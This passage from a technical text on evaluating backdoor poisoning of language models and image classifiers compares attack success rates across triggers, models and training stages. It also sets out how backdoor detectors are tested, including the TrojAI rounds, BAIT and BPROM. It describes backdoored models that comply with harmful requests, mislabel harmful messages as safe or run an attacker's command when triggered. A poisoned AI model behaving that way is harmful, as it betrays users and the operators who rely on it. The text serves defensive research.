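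A clean control model and repeated runs can show that the planted reviews caused the result. The other premises are all about setups the developer hasn't tried.

One well-controlled success is enough to prove that poisoning can install a backdoor in a review classifier, but it doesn't establish a typical success rate, the number of planted reviews needed elsewhere, or which of two attacks is stronger. The ranking of the image attacks described earlier reversed when the training set grew from 5,000 to 50,000 images. A failure proves even less, because an attacker needs only one setup that works. If "isinglass" had not worked, another word or longer training might have.

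### Other triggers

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers in agents poisoned to run an attacker's command. They tested three model sizes, and poison made up 0.1% of the pre-training data in every case. The table shows the share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Trigger | 0.6B parameters | 1.7B | 4B |
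|---|---|---|---|
| File path containing "anthropic" | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) |
| Rare string | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

In models of the same size, the file path trigger works 6 to 13 times as often as the rare string. The smallest model with the file path trigger has a higher average success rate than the largest model with the rare string. A team that tested only the rare string would have reported a weak attack.

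The trigger may not account for the whole gap. The file paths appeared in setup requests, where running a downloaded script is a plausible answer, while the rare string appeared in unrelated tasks. Testing both triggers in both kinds of request would separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the request.

Variations on the same kind of trigger made little difference. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the 4B models produced the command for 92.2% of prompts with file paths from the planted documents and 92.0% of prompts with new paths. Moving the rare string from a block of surrounding text to a random position in the task changed the final rate only from 10.5% to 12.5%. Researchers can therefore use a result for one file path to predict results for other such paths, but not reliably for a rare string.

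Results can also depend on the design of the planted documents, even when the trigger and target behaviour stay the same. When Hu and colleagues tried a second design with the same file-path trigger, command and model size, the rate was 3.2% instead of 92.7%.

### Other target behaviours and model families

The ToxScreen collection covers more behaviours and models. Hughes and colleagues publish the ASR for four target behaviours in six chat models, along with how often the same poisoned models show the behaviour without the trigger (in brackets here):

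| Model | Complying with harmful requests | Labeling harmful messages "safe" | Negative tone | Disparaging Elon Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% (11%) | 100% (13%) | 83% (2%) | 95% (0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 85% (1%) | 63% (0%) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 5% (2%) | 92% (3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% (23%) | 15% (1%) | 71% (1%) | 97% (0%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% (45%) | 70% (0%) | 75% (3%) | 55% (0%) |
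| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% (0%) | 96% (8%) | 8% (1%) | 100% (0%) |

False "safe" labels reach 100% on the three smallest models but only 15% on Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest rate of the six models. Yet Llama-3.1-8B has the highest rate of complying with harmful requests, at 82%. The subject matter can't explain this difference, because the planted examples for both behaviours come from the same collection of harmful requests. Testing only one behaviour would have given a misleading picture of how vulnerable the model is to the other.

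A failed attack also doesn't show that a model is safe from other attacks. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.3-70B hardly ever adopted a negative tone when the trigger appeared, yet they disparaged Musk in 92% and 100% of the answers that discussed him, so they can learn to be hostile in response to a cue. Every model in the table has at least one behaviour with an ASR of 79% or more, which supports the claim that all six can acquire backdoors.

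Whether Llama-3.1-8B is the most susceptible to compliance attacks depends on the measure. It complies with 82% of harmful requests with the trigger and 23% without it, a difference of 59 percentage points. The difference is larger for OLMo-3-7B, at 63 points, because that model almost never complies without the trigger. The 100% result for Qwen3-4B's labels also needs to be compared with results without the trigger, since nearly any random token had the same effect on a poisoned Qwen3-4B classifier.

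One combination has worked in two independent studies. Souly and colleagues also poisoned Llama-3.1-8B, and their model complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests, although they used a different trigger, different training data and a different judge. The two successes make it more likely that this model is easy to poison in this way, but they don't help predict what would happen with its safety labels.

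### The best of many attempts

Each ASR in the ToxScreen table is for the strongest backdoor that Hughes and colleagues obtained for that model and behaviour. They varied the trigger, its position and the poisoning rate across about 800 models, an average of about 33 for each of the 24 cells. The figures therefore show how well the best attempt in each cell worked, but give little information about a typical one.

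Picking the best result also exaggerates differences between cells with unequal numbers of attempts. Suppose that two models are equally susceptible, and that the success rates of different backdoors are normally distributed around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of five backdoors would average about 73% and the best of 30 about 91%, an 18-point gap due entirely to the number of attempts. Some of the variation also comes from chance in training, so rerunning the best setup would probably give a lower success rate than the published one.

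The same selection makes the low figures more informative. Llama-3.1-8B's false-label backdoors had success rates of 2% to 15%, so even the most successful one mostly failed. This is better evidence of resistance than a single failed attempt, but it covers only the triggers, poisoning rates and training settings that Hughes and colleagues tried.

Whether to publish the best result depends on the attacker. An attacker who can rehearse on a copy of the same public model can pick the best of many attempts. An attacker who plants text on the web, without knowing which model will train on it, gets a result closer to the average. Publishing the full distribution of results for each cell would cover both cases.

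### Larger models and later training

ToxScreen can't isolate the effect of size. Its six models come from four families, and only Llama appears at more than one size, but the three Llama models belong to different releases. Hughes and colleagues also trained the 70B model only with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The drop in negative tone from 71% at 8B to 8% at 70B could therefore reflect size, release or training method. LoRA doesn't block backdoors in general, since the 70B model scored 96% and 100% on other behaviours.

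Hu and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they trained models of one family from scratch on the same amount of text. Attack success rose with model size for both triggers. The lowest success rate among the 4B runs with the file path (87.9%) was higher than the highest among the 1.7B runs (83.5%). For the rare string, the ranges overlap so much that an experiment with one run per size could easily have found the opposite order.

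Hu and colleagues expect the far larger models used in practice to be at least as vulnerable as those they tested. This is an extrapolation, because the largest of their three model sizes is less than seven times the smallest. They acknowledge that confirming it would require much more computing power than they had.

The training stage at which researchers test a model can matter as much as its size. The 4B models produced the command for an average of 30.2% of file-path prompts after pre-training and 92.0% after clean fine-tuning on example conversations. The rate hardly changed after two further stages, which trained the models on preferences between answers (91.3%) and then on tasks with checkable results (92.7%). Hu and colleagues attribute the jump to the prompts' chat format, which a model hasn't yet learned right after pre-training.

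Clean training after the poison doesn't always have that effect. Zhang and colleagues' attack on refusals did not persist through chat training, although their gibberish attack did. So a test at the end of pre-training can underestimate or overestimate a backdoor's effect on the final model. Results from poisoned fine-tuning data, such as ToxScreen's, provide little evidence about persistence because no clean training follows.

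### Constant or rising with size?

Hu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who found that a fixed number of planted documents worked about equally well from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In their main comparisons, both groups kept the amount of poison the same at every size, so the conflict can't come from larger models receiving more poison. But the studies differ in other ways:

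| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Gibberish | One exact command |
| Time of the test | During and at the end of pre-training | Also after clean training into an agent |
| Measure of success | Rise in average perplexity | Share of prompts that produce the command |
| Clean data | Grows with the model | 100 billion tokens at every size |

The later training is a plausible explanation. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through it, and their results before that training show no steady trend with model size. With the file path, the averages from the smallest model to the largest were 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2% straight after pre-training, and 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0% after the first fine-tuning stage. This evidence is weak because the earlier test used a chat format that none of the models had learned,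 and the three 4B runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%.

The command may also be harder to learn than gibberish. A model can produce gibberish in many ways, but it has to reproduce the attacker's web address exactly, and larger models may memorise such details better. The measure of success could matter too, because the average rise in perplexity can stay high while the share of affected prompts changes. The choice of measure seems less likely to explain everything, because Souly and colleagues' models of different sizes also developed the backdoor at similar points in training.

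The amount of clean data might also explain the difference between the two studies' results. If larger models learn more from each planted document but extra clean text dilutes its effect, the two influences could cancel out in Souly and colleagues' design but not in Hu and colleagues'. However, when Souly and colleagues halved and doubled the clean data for their two smaller models, the attack's success rate hardly changed, which is evidence against this explanation over that range.

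Hu and colleagues also did some runs that were closer to the other design, with clean data growing along with the model. With 50,000 planted documents and the rare string, the final success rates were 0.6% at 0.6B, 20.8% at 1.7B and 0.8% at 4B. The rate neither stayed constant nor rose steadily, which contradicts their statement that success increases with size in every configuration. Each figure comes from one training run, so chance may explain the peak. The 1.7B model even had a higher rate than all three main runs at its size, which had about ten times as many planted documents. With 250 documents and the file path, success was constant across sizes only because no model ever produced the command.

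A crossed experiment could decide between the explanations. Researchers would plant both behaviours in models of several sizes, hold the number of planted documents fixed, and score every model by the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour, before and after the same clean training. The test before that training would use plain text, so that the chat format couldn't hide a backdoor. They would do this once with equal clean data and once with clean data that grows with the model. The explanations make different predictions:

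| If the cause is | The experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The target behaviour | The command succeeds more often in larger models even before later training, while gibberish does not |
| The later training | Neither behaviour depends on size before it, but both do afterwards |
| The measure of success | Gibberish rises with size before later training when scored by the share of prompts |
| The clean data | Success rises with size when clean data is equal, but not when it grows with the model |

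There may be more than one cause, which the crossed design would also reveal. Part of the test would take little work, because Souly and colleagues could rescore any saved outputs from their existing models by the share of prompts that produced gibberish.

The full experiment needs a lot of compute but is feasible. At Hu and colleagues' three sizes, with three training runs per combination, it takes 30 poisoned pre-training runs. This count includes only one amount of clean data for the 4B model, because its equal and scaled amounts are both 100 billion tokens. Based on their published training times, and assuming that time is proportional to the amount of text, the poisoned runs would take about 900 GPU-days, or roughly four months on a machine with eight of the GPUs they used. The clean controls would take additional time.

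### Earlier results from image classifiers

Researchers who worked on images had met the same problem years before. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, noted that differing methods made it impossible to compare published attacks directly. They tested four triggers on three network architectures and two datasets, one of flower photographs and the other CIFAR-10. In each case, poisoned images replaced 10% of the images in the attacker's target class. The table gives average success rates for three of the triggers:

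| Architecture | Dataset | Black square | Striped overlay | Low-variance pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Flowers | 75% | 24% | 26% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 74% | 90% | 55% |
| NasNet | Flowers | 65% | 18% | 6% |
| NasNet | CIFAR-10 | 74% | 63% | 6% |
| NasNet-Mobile | Flowers | 33% | 14% | 12% |
| NasNet-Mobile | CIFAR-10 | 67% | 79% | 16% |

On flowers, the black square succeeds more often than the stripes with every architecture. On CIFAR-10, the stripes succeed more often with two of the three architectures. Averaged over all six combinations of dataset and architecture, the square succeeds 65% of the time and the stripes 48%, but this ranking is wrong for two of them. The comparison between datasets is also flawed because CIFAR-10 has far more images per class, so the same 10% poisoning rate meant several times as many poisoned images.

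Decisions the developer makes for other reasons can also change the result. Truong and colleagues tested regularisation, which adds a term to the training objective to discourage certain kinds of internal representation. Over 50 training runs per method, one form lowered the average success rate of the black square from 82% to 51%, while other forms had smaller effects or none. The same architecture, dataset and trigger averaged 75% in the table above, rather than 82%, so differences of a few points between setups probably mean little.

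They also retrained the poisoned networks briefly on a smaller clean dataset. The black square's success rate on flowers dropped from 75% to 8% in ResNet-50 and from 65% to 18% in NasNet. Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived much more clean training, so it isn't safe to assume that clean training generally removes backdoors or that it generally fails to.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach on a much larger scale. It tested eight attacks against nine defences and without any defence, at five poisoning rates, on four datasets and five architectures, which gives up to 8,000 evaluations (8 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 5). An extended version (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reached 11,492 evaluations, with 12 attacks and 16 defences.

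These totals make the evidence on whether results carry over to other attacks look broader than it is. The 8,000 evaluations include only 800 attack setups before defences are applied, and those setups use only eight attacks. Adding datasets or defences gives more detail about those eight attacks but no information about others.

Wu and colleagues found that several attacks, including BadNets, failed to plant a backdoor in the EfficientNet-B3 architecture, while PreAct-ResNet18 was easy to backdoor. These failures are weak evidence that EfficientNet-B3 itself offers protection, because it also learned the ordinary task poorly. All the architectures were trained with the same basic procedure, and without poisoned data EfficientNet-B3 reached only 64.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.9% for PreAct-ResNet18. A network that has trouble learning to classify images may also have trouble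 learning a trigger, so better training might make EfficientNet-B3 both more accurate and easier to backdoor.

The crossed design also revealed effects that would have been hard to predict from each factor alone. One defence tries to isolate poisoned images early in training. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, all 500 images it isolated were clean when the poisoning rate was 5%, and all 500 were poisoned when the rate was 10%. Testing at only one of these rates would have given a misleading picture of how well the defence works.

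### Designs that support wider claims

A crossed experiment tests every combination of its factors' levels. Otherwise, the effect of one factor can be mistaken for the effect of another. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two well-known image attacks whose developers had used different triggers, datasets and networks, so readers could not tell from the published figures which attack was stronger.

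The number of training runs grows quickly. Four triggers, four target behaviours and four models make 64 combinations, or 192 runs with three seeds each. A Latin square design needs only 16 combinations, because it pairs each trigger with each behaviour and each model exactly once. It gives a fair average for every trigger, but it assumes that the factors don't interact. The ToxScreen results suggest that they interact strongly, since the same model can be the most susceptible to one behaviour and the least susceptible to another. For backdoors, it therefore seems better to test every combination of a few factors than a small share of the combinations of many.

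Another safeguard is to hold some attacks out while developing the method. Experimenters make many choices, such as how long to train, where to insert the trigger and how to score the output. If they make these choices while looking at the results for a set of attacks, those results will look better than the results for new attacks. Hughes and colleagues, for example, trained the backdoors for negative tone and for Musk for more passes through the data because these subtler behaviours needed more training. That is reasonable when building a collection of working backdoors, but the success rates then describe attacks with adjusted settings. To estimate how an unfamiliar attack would do, they would have to fix the settings first and then test behaviours they had not used to choose them.

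To test whether results carry over to new attacks, experimenters have to hold out a whole kind of trigger or a whole target behaviour. Hughes and colleagues also tested their models on harmful requests from sources absent from the training data, and found that success rates remained high. This shows that the backdoors work on new requests, but it doesn't involve a new attack. Holding out a random fifth of the 800 models wouldn't either, because most of the held-out models would have near-copies among the rest that differ only in the trigger's position or the poisoning rate.

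The organisers of TrojAI came close to this by not telling competing teams which attacks were used on the test models. Pang and colleagues point out that nobody can then tell which attacks a given defence handles well. Organisers could avoid this problem by revealing the attacks after scoring.

Whatever the experiment's design, averages should be reported with the individual results. Across the six ToxScreen models, the attack success rate (ASR) averages 54% for complying with harmful requests and 55% for negative tone. The compliance rates are spread between 22% and 82%. For negative tone, four models have rates between 71% and 85% and two have rates below 10%, so none is close to the average.

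### Sampling attacks from a population

To test whether most attacks of some type succeed, a researcher could sample attack setups at random, as pollsters sample people. The researcher would list the triggers, behaviours, models and training procedures of interest, set the probability of choosing each combination, and draw a sample. Each setup then counts as one observation, however many prompts the researcher tests it on.

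If the attack succeeds in all K setups drawn, by a standard fixed beforehand, then with 95% confidence it would succeed in at least this share of the population:

**Lower limit = 0.05^(1/K)**

Six successes out of six put the limit at only 61%. Ten raise it to 74%, and it takes 59 to reach 95%.

Existing collections, even large ones, are not such samples. The ToxScreen researchers selected six well-known public models. Wu and colleagues chose attacks that were classics or had appeared at leading conferences and journals, and left out methods that were hard to reproduce. These rules make sense for a benchmark, but they favour attacks that work reliably. An attack that fails in most setups is less likely to be published, so the average success rate in a benchmark probably overstates the average for all the attacks people have tried.

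Testing 59 setups is feasible for fine-tuning, as a collection of 800 models shows. For pre-training, Hu and colleagues needed 4.5 days on 16 GPUs to train one 4B model, so training 59 such models once each would take more than 4,200 GPU-days. A practical compromise is to sample widely among fine-tuning setups and use the few feasible pre-training runs to check whether the most important results hold there. This only works if the two stages behave alike, and the persistence results give some reason to doubt that they do.

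The choice of population can also decide the result. A company testing its own model has an incentive to include attacks that the model resists, while researchers presenting a new attack have an incentive to include models on which it works. An outside body could draw up the list, or the experimenters could publish it before training anything, which would at least prevent them from dropping inconvenient setups later. Neither step makes the list resemble real attacks, because nobody has a register of those and attackers will avoid setups they know to be weak. A random sample supports claims about the list it came from, but any wider claim depends on an argument that the list is reasonably representative.

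Publishing each setup's result lets readers who disagree with the list apply their own weights. In the ToxScreen table, a company that filters harmful messages with language models would care most about false "safe" labels, where the average ASR is 80%, while a chatbot company might care more about compliance, where the average is 54%. For a company that has already chosen Llama-3.1-8B, that model's own results of 15% and 82% are more relevant than either average.

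## Testing detectors when the trigger is unknown

Published success rates help a company vet its chosen model only if the company knows which trigger to try. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger needs a detector, and testing one takes a different kind of experiment. The sample is a set of models, some poisoned and some clean, and the outcome is the detector's verdict on each. Each model counts as one observation, even if the detector runs ten thousand prompts through it, because those prompts lead to a single verdict.

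### Three ways to find a backdoor

A detector that examines the review classifier with the "isinglass" backdoor might only flag the model as probably poisoned. It might find an input that causes the behaviour, such as the word "fibreglass", if adding it makes the classifier label many negative reviews as positive. Or it might recover the actual trigger, "isinglass".

Each kind of result needs to be scored differently. A flag is either right or wrong. An input that causes the behaviour has to work on new reviews and should work much less well on a clean control model. To score a recovered trigger, the tester needs a record of what the organisers planted.

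A detector can flag a model as poisoned without finding the trigger. Weight analysis, for example, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, so it doesn't need to run the model on any inputs. Trigger inversion starts from a suspected target behaviour and searches for an input that produces it. The search can find such an input even in a model that nobody has poisoned, since ordinary models have weaknesses too.

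Image triggers can also be recovered to varying degrees. Reese and colleagues describe a competition that showed recovered triggers to 100 people, who had to identify each one from eight options. With one method developed in the TrojAI programme, 92% of them recognised a clownfish but only 3% recognised an apple, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

### Error rates and the ROC curve

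Two rates describe a set of verdicts:

**True positive rate = poisoned models flagged ÷ all poisoned models**

**False positive rate = clean models flagged ÷ all clean models**

Most detectors give each model a score for how suspicious it looks, and flag models that score above a threshold. Suppose three poisoned models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three poisoned models and wrongly flags one of the three clean ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three poisoned models and still wrongly flags only one clean one.

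The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. In the example, the poisoned model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every poisoned model above every clean one has an AUC of 1.

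The AUC can be used to compare detectors without choosing a threshold, but it can hide large differences between them. For example, two hypothetical detectors could both have an AUC of 0.9. Detector A ranks 80% of poisoned models above all clean ones and can't distinguish the rest from clean models. Detector B ranks 80% of clean models below all poisoned ones and can't distinguish the rest from poisoned models.

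| Detector | AUC | Poisoned models caught at a false positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | about 80% |
| B | 0.90 | 5% |

An auditor who has to keep false alarms rare would find A very useful and B almost worthless.

### When few models are poisoned

False alarms matter so much because most models that an auditor checks are probably clean. Suppose 1% of 10,000 models are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It flags 90 of the 100 poisoned models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. In general, if a share π of the models is poisoned,

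**Share of alarms that are right = π × TPR ÷ [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]**

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. On a benchmark in which half the models are poisoned, the same detector would be right in 95% of its alarms. The detector hasn't changed, so a benchmark's share of correct alarms can't be carried over to a population with fewer poisoned models.

The detector in the example is still useful for screening. Only ten of the 9,415 models it doesn't flag are poisoned, and the auditor can examine the 585 flagged ones more closely. Running a second detector with the same error rates on those 585 would keep 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, raising the share of true alarms to 77%. This assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes. If both react to the same natural weaknesses in clean models, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

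If 1% of models are poisoned, a detector's false positive rate must be about 0.9% or lower for at least half of its alarms to be correct. Showing this with 95% confidence requires testing about 330 clean models without a false alarm, more than most benchmarks contain.

### The TrojAI rounds

TrojAI, the US intelligence community's programme, is the largest test of this kind. Its organisers built 27 collections of models between 2020 and 2024. For most rounds, they split the models into three sets. They published a training set for competing teams to develop their detectors on. They kept a test set on their own computers and ran the teams' programs there without internet access, so that nobody could inspect the models by hand. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, which might have let them gradually fit their detectors to the test set. The organisers kept a third set to check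 for this.

The first rounds used image classifiers trained from scratch to recognise invented traffic signs. The triggers were coloured shapes or filters that changed the colour of the whole image. Some worked only on one type of sign or in one position, and the organisers included non-working versions as decoys. Later rounds moved to text classifiers, object detectors, simulated agents, security software and language models of up to 9 billion parameters. Over time, the organisers published fewer models for training detectors, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned, because a real defender rarely has hundreds of labelled models.

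The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger-inversion methods in seven of the rounds.

| Round | Task | Training models | Test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 |
| April 2021 | Judging the sentiment of texts | 48 | 480 | 0.94 |
| February 2023 | Locating objects in images | 121 | 185 | 0.93 |
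| August 2023 | Steering a simulated agent | 222 | 296 | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Recognising malicious network traffic | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generating text (language models) | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

These are the best results, and other teams often did much worse. In February 2021, three teams had AUCs of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61 on the same task.

The perfect score on language models rests on 12 test models. If six were poisoned, random scores would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them perfectly, so the detectors were almost certainly picking up a real difference between poisoned and clean models. But catching all six poisoned models is compatible with a true positive rate as low as 61%, and raising no false alarms on six clean models is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 39%. With a 39% false positive rate, nearly all alarms would be false if 1% of models were poisoned.

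The organisers first ranked teams by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p) over the models, where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct verdict. Lower is better, and a detector that gives every model a 50% chance of being poisoned scores 0.69. In the August 2020 round, one team's detector had an AUC of 0.71, which is better than chance, but a few very confident mistakes raised its cross-entropy to 6.19. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without helping them find backdoors, and the organisers switched to AUC as the main metric.

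### Artefacts in the test models

A detector can also succeed by exploiting the way the organisers made their poisoned models. One trigger in the April 2024 round was "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrase appeared so often in the poisoned model's training data that the model completed "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", which revealed the trigger.

BAIT, the winning method in that round, searched for the attacker's output text rather than the trigger. It tried each word-piece in the vocabulary as the start of that text and checked whether the model predicted a single continuation with near certainty. This worked because the backdoors in that round made the model produce a fixed sentence. In a later round, the organisers planted backdoors that made a model answer the question properly and then advertise a fictional product, in different words each time. The AUC of 1.00 is therefore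 good evidence about backdoors with fixed outputs, but weaker evidence about those whose outputs vary.

The position of the attacker's fixed text also affected detection. Evaluators trained simple classifiers to recognise triggered prompts from the internal activity of the April 2024 models. The average AUC was 0.998 when the organisers had trained the models with the text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the text could come anywhere after it.

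Fine-tuning all the test models from the same public model creates another shortcut, because a detector can compare each one with the original and look for unusual changes. The TrojAI organisers trained models from scratch where they could, but doing so with language models would have cost too much.

The organisers also selected for backdoors that worked well. In the April 2024 round, a poisoned model qualified only if each of its triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%. Evaluators later tested detectors on 12 models that had missed this standard. The four leading detectors, which all had an AUC of 1.00 in the official test, did worse on these models, and the worst of them did about as well as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, the median AUC was less than 0.05 lower on models with much weaker backdoors. A low ASR therefore makes some backdoors harder to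 detect, but not all.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that detectors' accuracy depends strongly on how intensely the attacker trained the backdoor.

### From one round to the next

TrojAI's evaluators tested whether detectors transfer between rounds by running the detectors from three successive image rounds on the models from all three. Most detectors did well only on models from their own round, even though the tasks were very similar. One team's detectors from the middle round did poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Another team improved with practice, and some of its detectors from the last round also worked well on the first round's models and tolerably on the second's.

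The evaluators measured transfer by cross-entropy, which makes the failures hard to interpret. A detector may rank unfamiliar models correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme, or it may rank them incorrectly. A new threshold would fix only the first problem. Reporting AUC for the same runs would distinguish the two.

Repeated submissions seem to have caused little overfitting to the test set. In the examples that Reese and colleagues examined, detectors' results on the test set were not clearly better than on the set held in reserve. Detectors did overfit to the published training models, often performing better on them than on hidden ones. Moving a method from images to text took substantial new work, even when the general idea stayed the same.

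### ToxScreen's search through 24,000 tokens

In ToxScreen's tests of trigger recovery, Hughes and colleagues assume the auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model and cannot be sure the model is poisoned.

Their most successful method is the search described earlier, which tries about 24,000 random tokens in about 150 prompts each, or about 3.6 million trials per model. They added the planted trigger to the pool of tokens and ranked all the candidates by attack success rate.

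The method ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Random ranking would put it first about once in 24,000 searches, so the method works for some backdoors. Three other methods, which adjust a piece of text step by step to make the target behaviour more likely, never recovered the trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

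Hughes and colleagues write in their abstract that the search recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. Recovering 14 of 28 triggers supports that claim only if the other 14 backdoors were ineffective, but the search can also miss an effective trigger because random tokens work nearly as well.

A candidate's ASR is evidence of a planted trigger only if it is well above the ASR of random tokens. In the Llama-3.1-8B search, the median random token reached 53%. The planted trigger stood out, but one with an ASR of 55% would not have. In the Qwen3-4B safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but this is almost no evidence that it was planted, because 97% of random tokens also changed the label. When the same base model was poisoned to comply with harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th among the candidates.

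With so many candidates, chance further raises the score that a real trigger must beat. If 24,000 random tokens each had a true success rate of 53% and were each tested in 150 independent trials, the highest observed rate would still be about 70%. An auditor can remove most of this effect by retesting the leading candidates on new prompts, but some ordinary words will still score well because they do change the model's behaviour.

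Including the planted trigger in the pool also makes the test easier than a real audit. With a vocabulary the size of Khilar's, a random sample of 24,000 would contain a one-token trigger only about half the time. A pool of single tokens couldn't contain a four-token phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Hughes and colleagues also inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, a position an auditor wouldn't know.

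This search therefore measures whether an auditor would recognise the trigger after coming across it. Researchers could test whether the auditor would find anything useful without seeing the trigger by leaving it out of the pool, running the search on poisoned and clean models, and flagging models based on the best remaining candidate. This would also give a false positive rate, which a count of recovered triggers does not.

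### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues propose a second measurement to reduce the number of false leads. It uses σ₁, a measure of how strongly small changes in the input alter the influence of the model's weights on a behaviour such as refusing. They expect a planted trigger to bypass the usual mechanism for refusing, which should make σ₁ fall. For each candidate c they compute

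**ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate ÷ σ₁ without it**

Keeping only candidates with a high ASR and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the paper's description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the 0.80 may have been chosen after the results were known. Testing new models with a cut-off fixed in advance would show how well the measurement works.

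They also suggest that a model which misbehaves after so many random words is suspicious even if the auditor never finds the trigger. Such a model may well be unsafe to use, but it isn't necessarily poisoned. The original Mistral chat model described earlier answered 84% of harmful requests with no trigger and no planted examples. As with abnormal TruthfulQA scores, the auditor needs to know what is normal for that kind of model.

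### Attacks the detector has never met

Searching for a trigger is impractical when it could be almost anything, so some detectors instead look for a side effect that many backdoors might share. Researchers test these detectors by training them on one attack and trying them on others.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, tested BPROM, a detector for image classifiers that needs only the suspicious model's outputs. BPROM surrounds images from an unrelated task with a border of adjustable noise, then tunes the border until the model performs the new task as well as it can. A poisoned model should adapt less well than a clean one. They argue that a backdoor makes the attacker's target class adjoin every other class inside the model, which fits the new task badly. In one experiment, accuracy on the new task was 33% when the backdoors had one target class and 24% when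 they had two.

To use this effect to detect poisoned models, they trained ten clean classifiers and ten poisoned with the BadNets attack, then trained a detector to tell the two groups apart by their outputs on the new task. They tested it on 30 clean and 30 poisoned models, using nine attacks in all. Their main comparison covered BadNets and seven attacks that were new to the detector. The average AUC across these eight was 1.000 on the CIFAR-10 images and 0.983 on traffic signs.

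BPROM transferred impressively between attacks, but the test models resembled its training models in other ways. The training models had learned the same task as the suspicious ones, from a small set of clean images that the defender is assumed to have. A perfect score is also limited evidence when few clean models are tested. Zero false alarms among 30 clean models is compatible with a false positive rate of 9.5%. At that rate, if 1% of models were poisoned, only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

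Other results in the paper vary more. When Huang and colleagues changed the amount of poison on CIFAR-10, the AUC for one attack ranged from 0.607 to 1.000, although they describe the detector's performance as stable. BPROM also performs poorly on backdoors that send each class to a different target. This fits the explanation of how BPROM works, because no single class then borders on all the others.

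### Shared structure in language models

In June 2026, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* looked for a side effect that different backdoors share in language models. It used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each backdoor, the researchers found the ten features whose activity differed most between the poisoned model and a clean one on the same triggered prompts. In Qwen3-8B, five features were in the top ten for at least two of three quite different backdoors.

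The five features also seem to help cause the behaviour. In tests on a backdoor that was not used to choose the features, suppressing one of them reduced the attack success rate by 96%, and strengthening another produced the target behaviour on 89% of prompts without the trigger. The effects were much weaker on a backdoor installed by directly editing the weights, so the shared structure does not extend to every backdoor.

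The researchers then trained a classifier on features from a single backdoor, which made models comply with harmful requests, and applied it to other backdoors without retraining. Its AUC, averaged over backdoors, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. An AUC of 0.60 is only slightly better than guessing. On the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the classifier did no better than a simpler comparison of average activity (0.66 versus 0.67).

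These figures aren't comparable with BPROM's because the classifier separates triggered prompts from untriggered ones within a poisoned model, whereas BPROM separates poisoned models from clean ones. Huang and colleagues show the importance of this difference with an existing detector of triggered images, which had an AUC of 0.81 on a poisoned model but 0.45 on a clean one. A clean model has no backdoor, so anything the detector flags there is a false alarm.

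A detector of triggered prompts could still protect a deployed model by catching the trigger when an attacker sends it. To use the detector in an audit, someone would first have to find triggered prompts. The experiment also needs a control in which the detector is run on a clean model with the same prompts. If it separated triggered from ordinary prompts equally well there, it would be reacting to the triggers' unusual wording and not to a backdoor.

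### Other inputs that activate the backdoor

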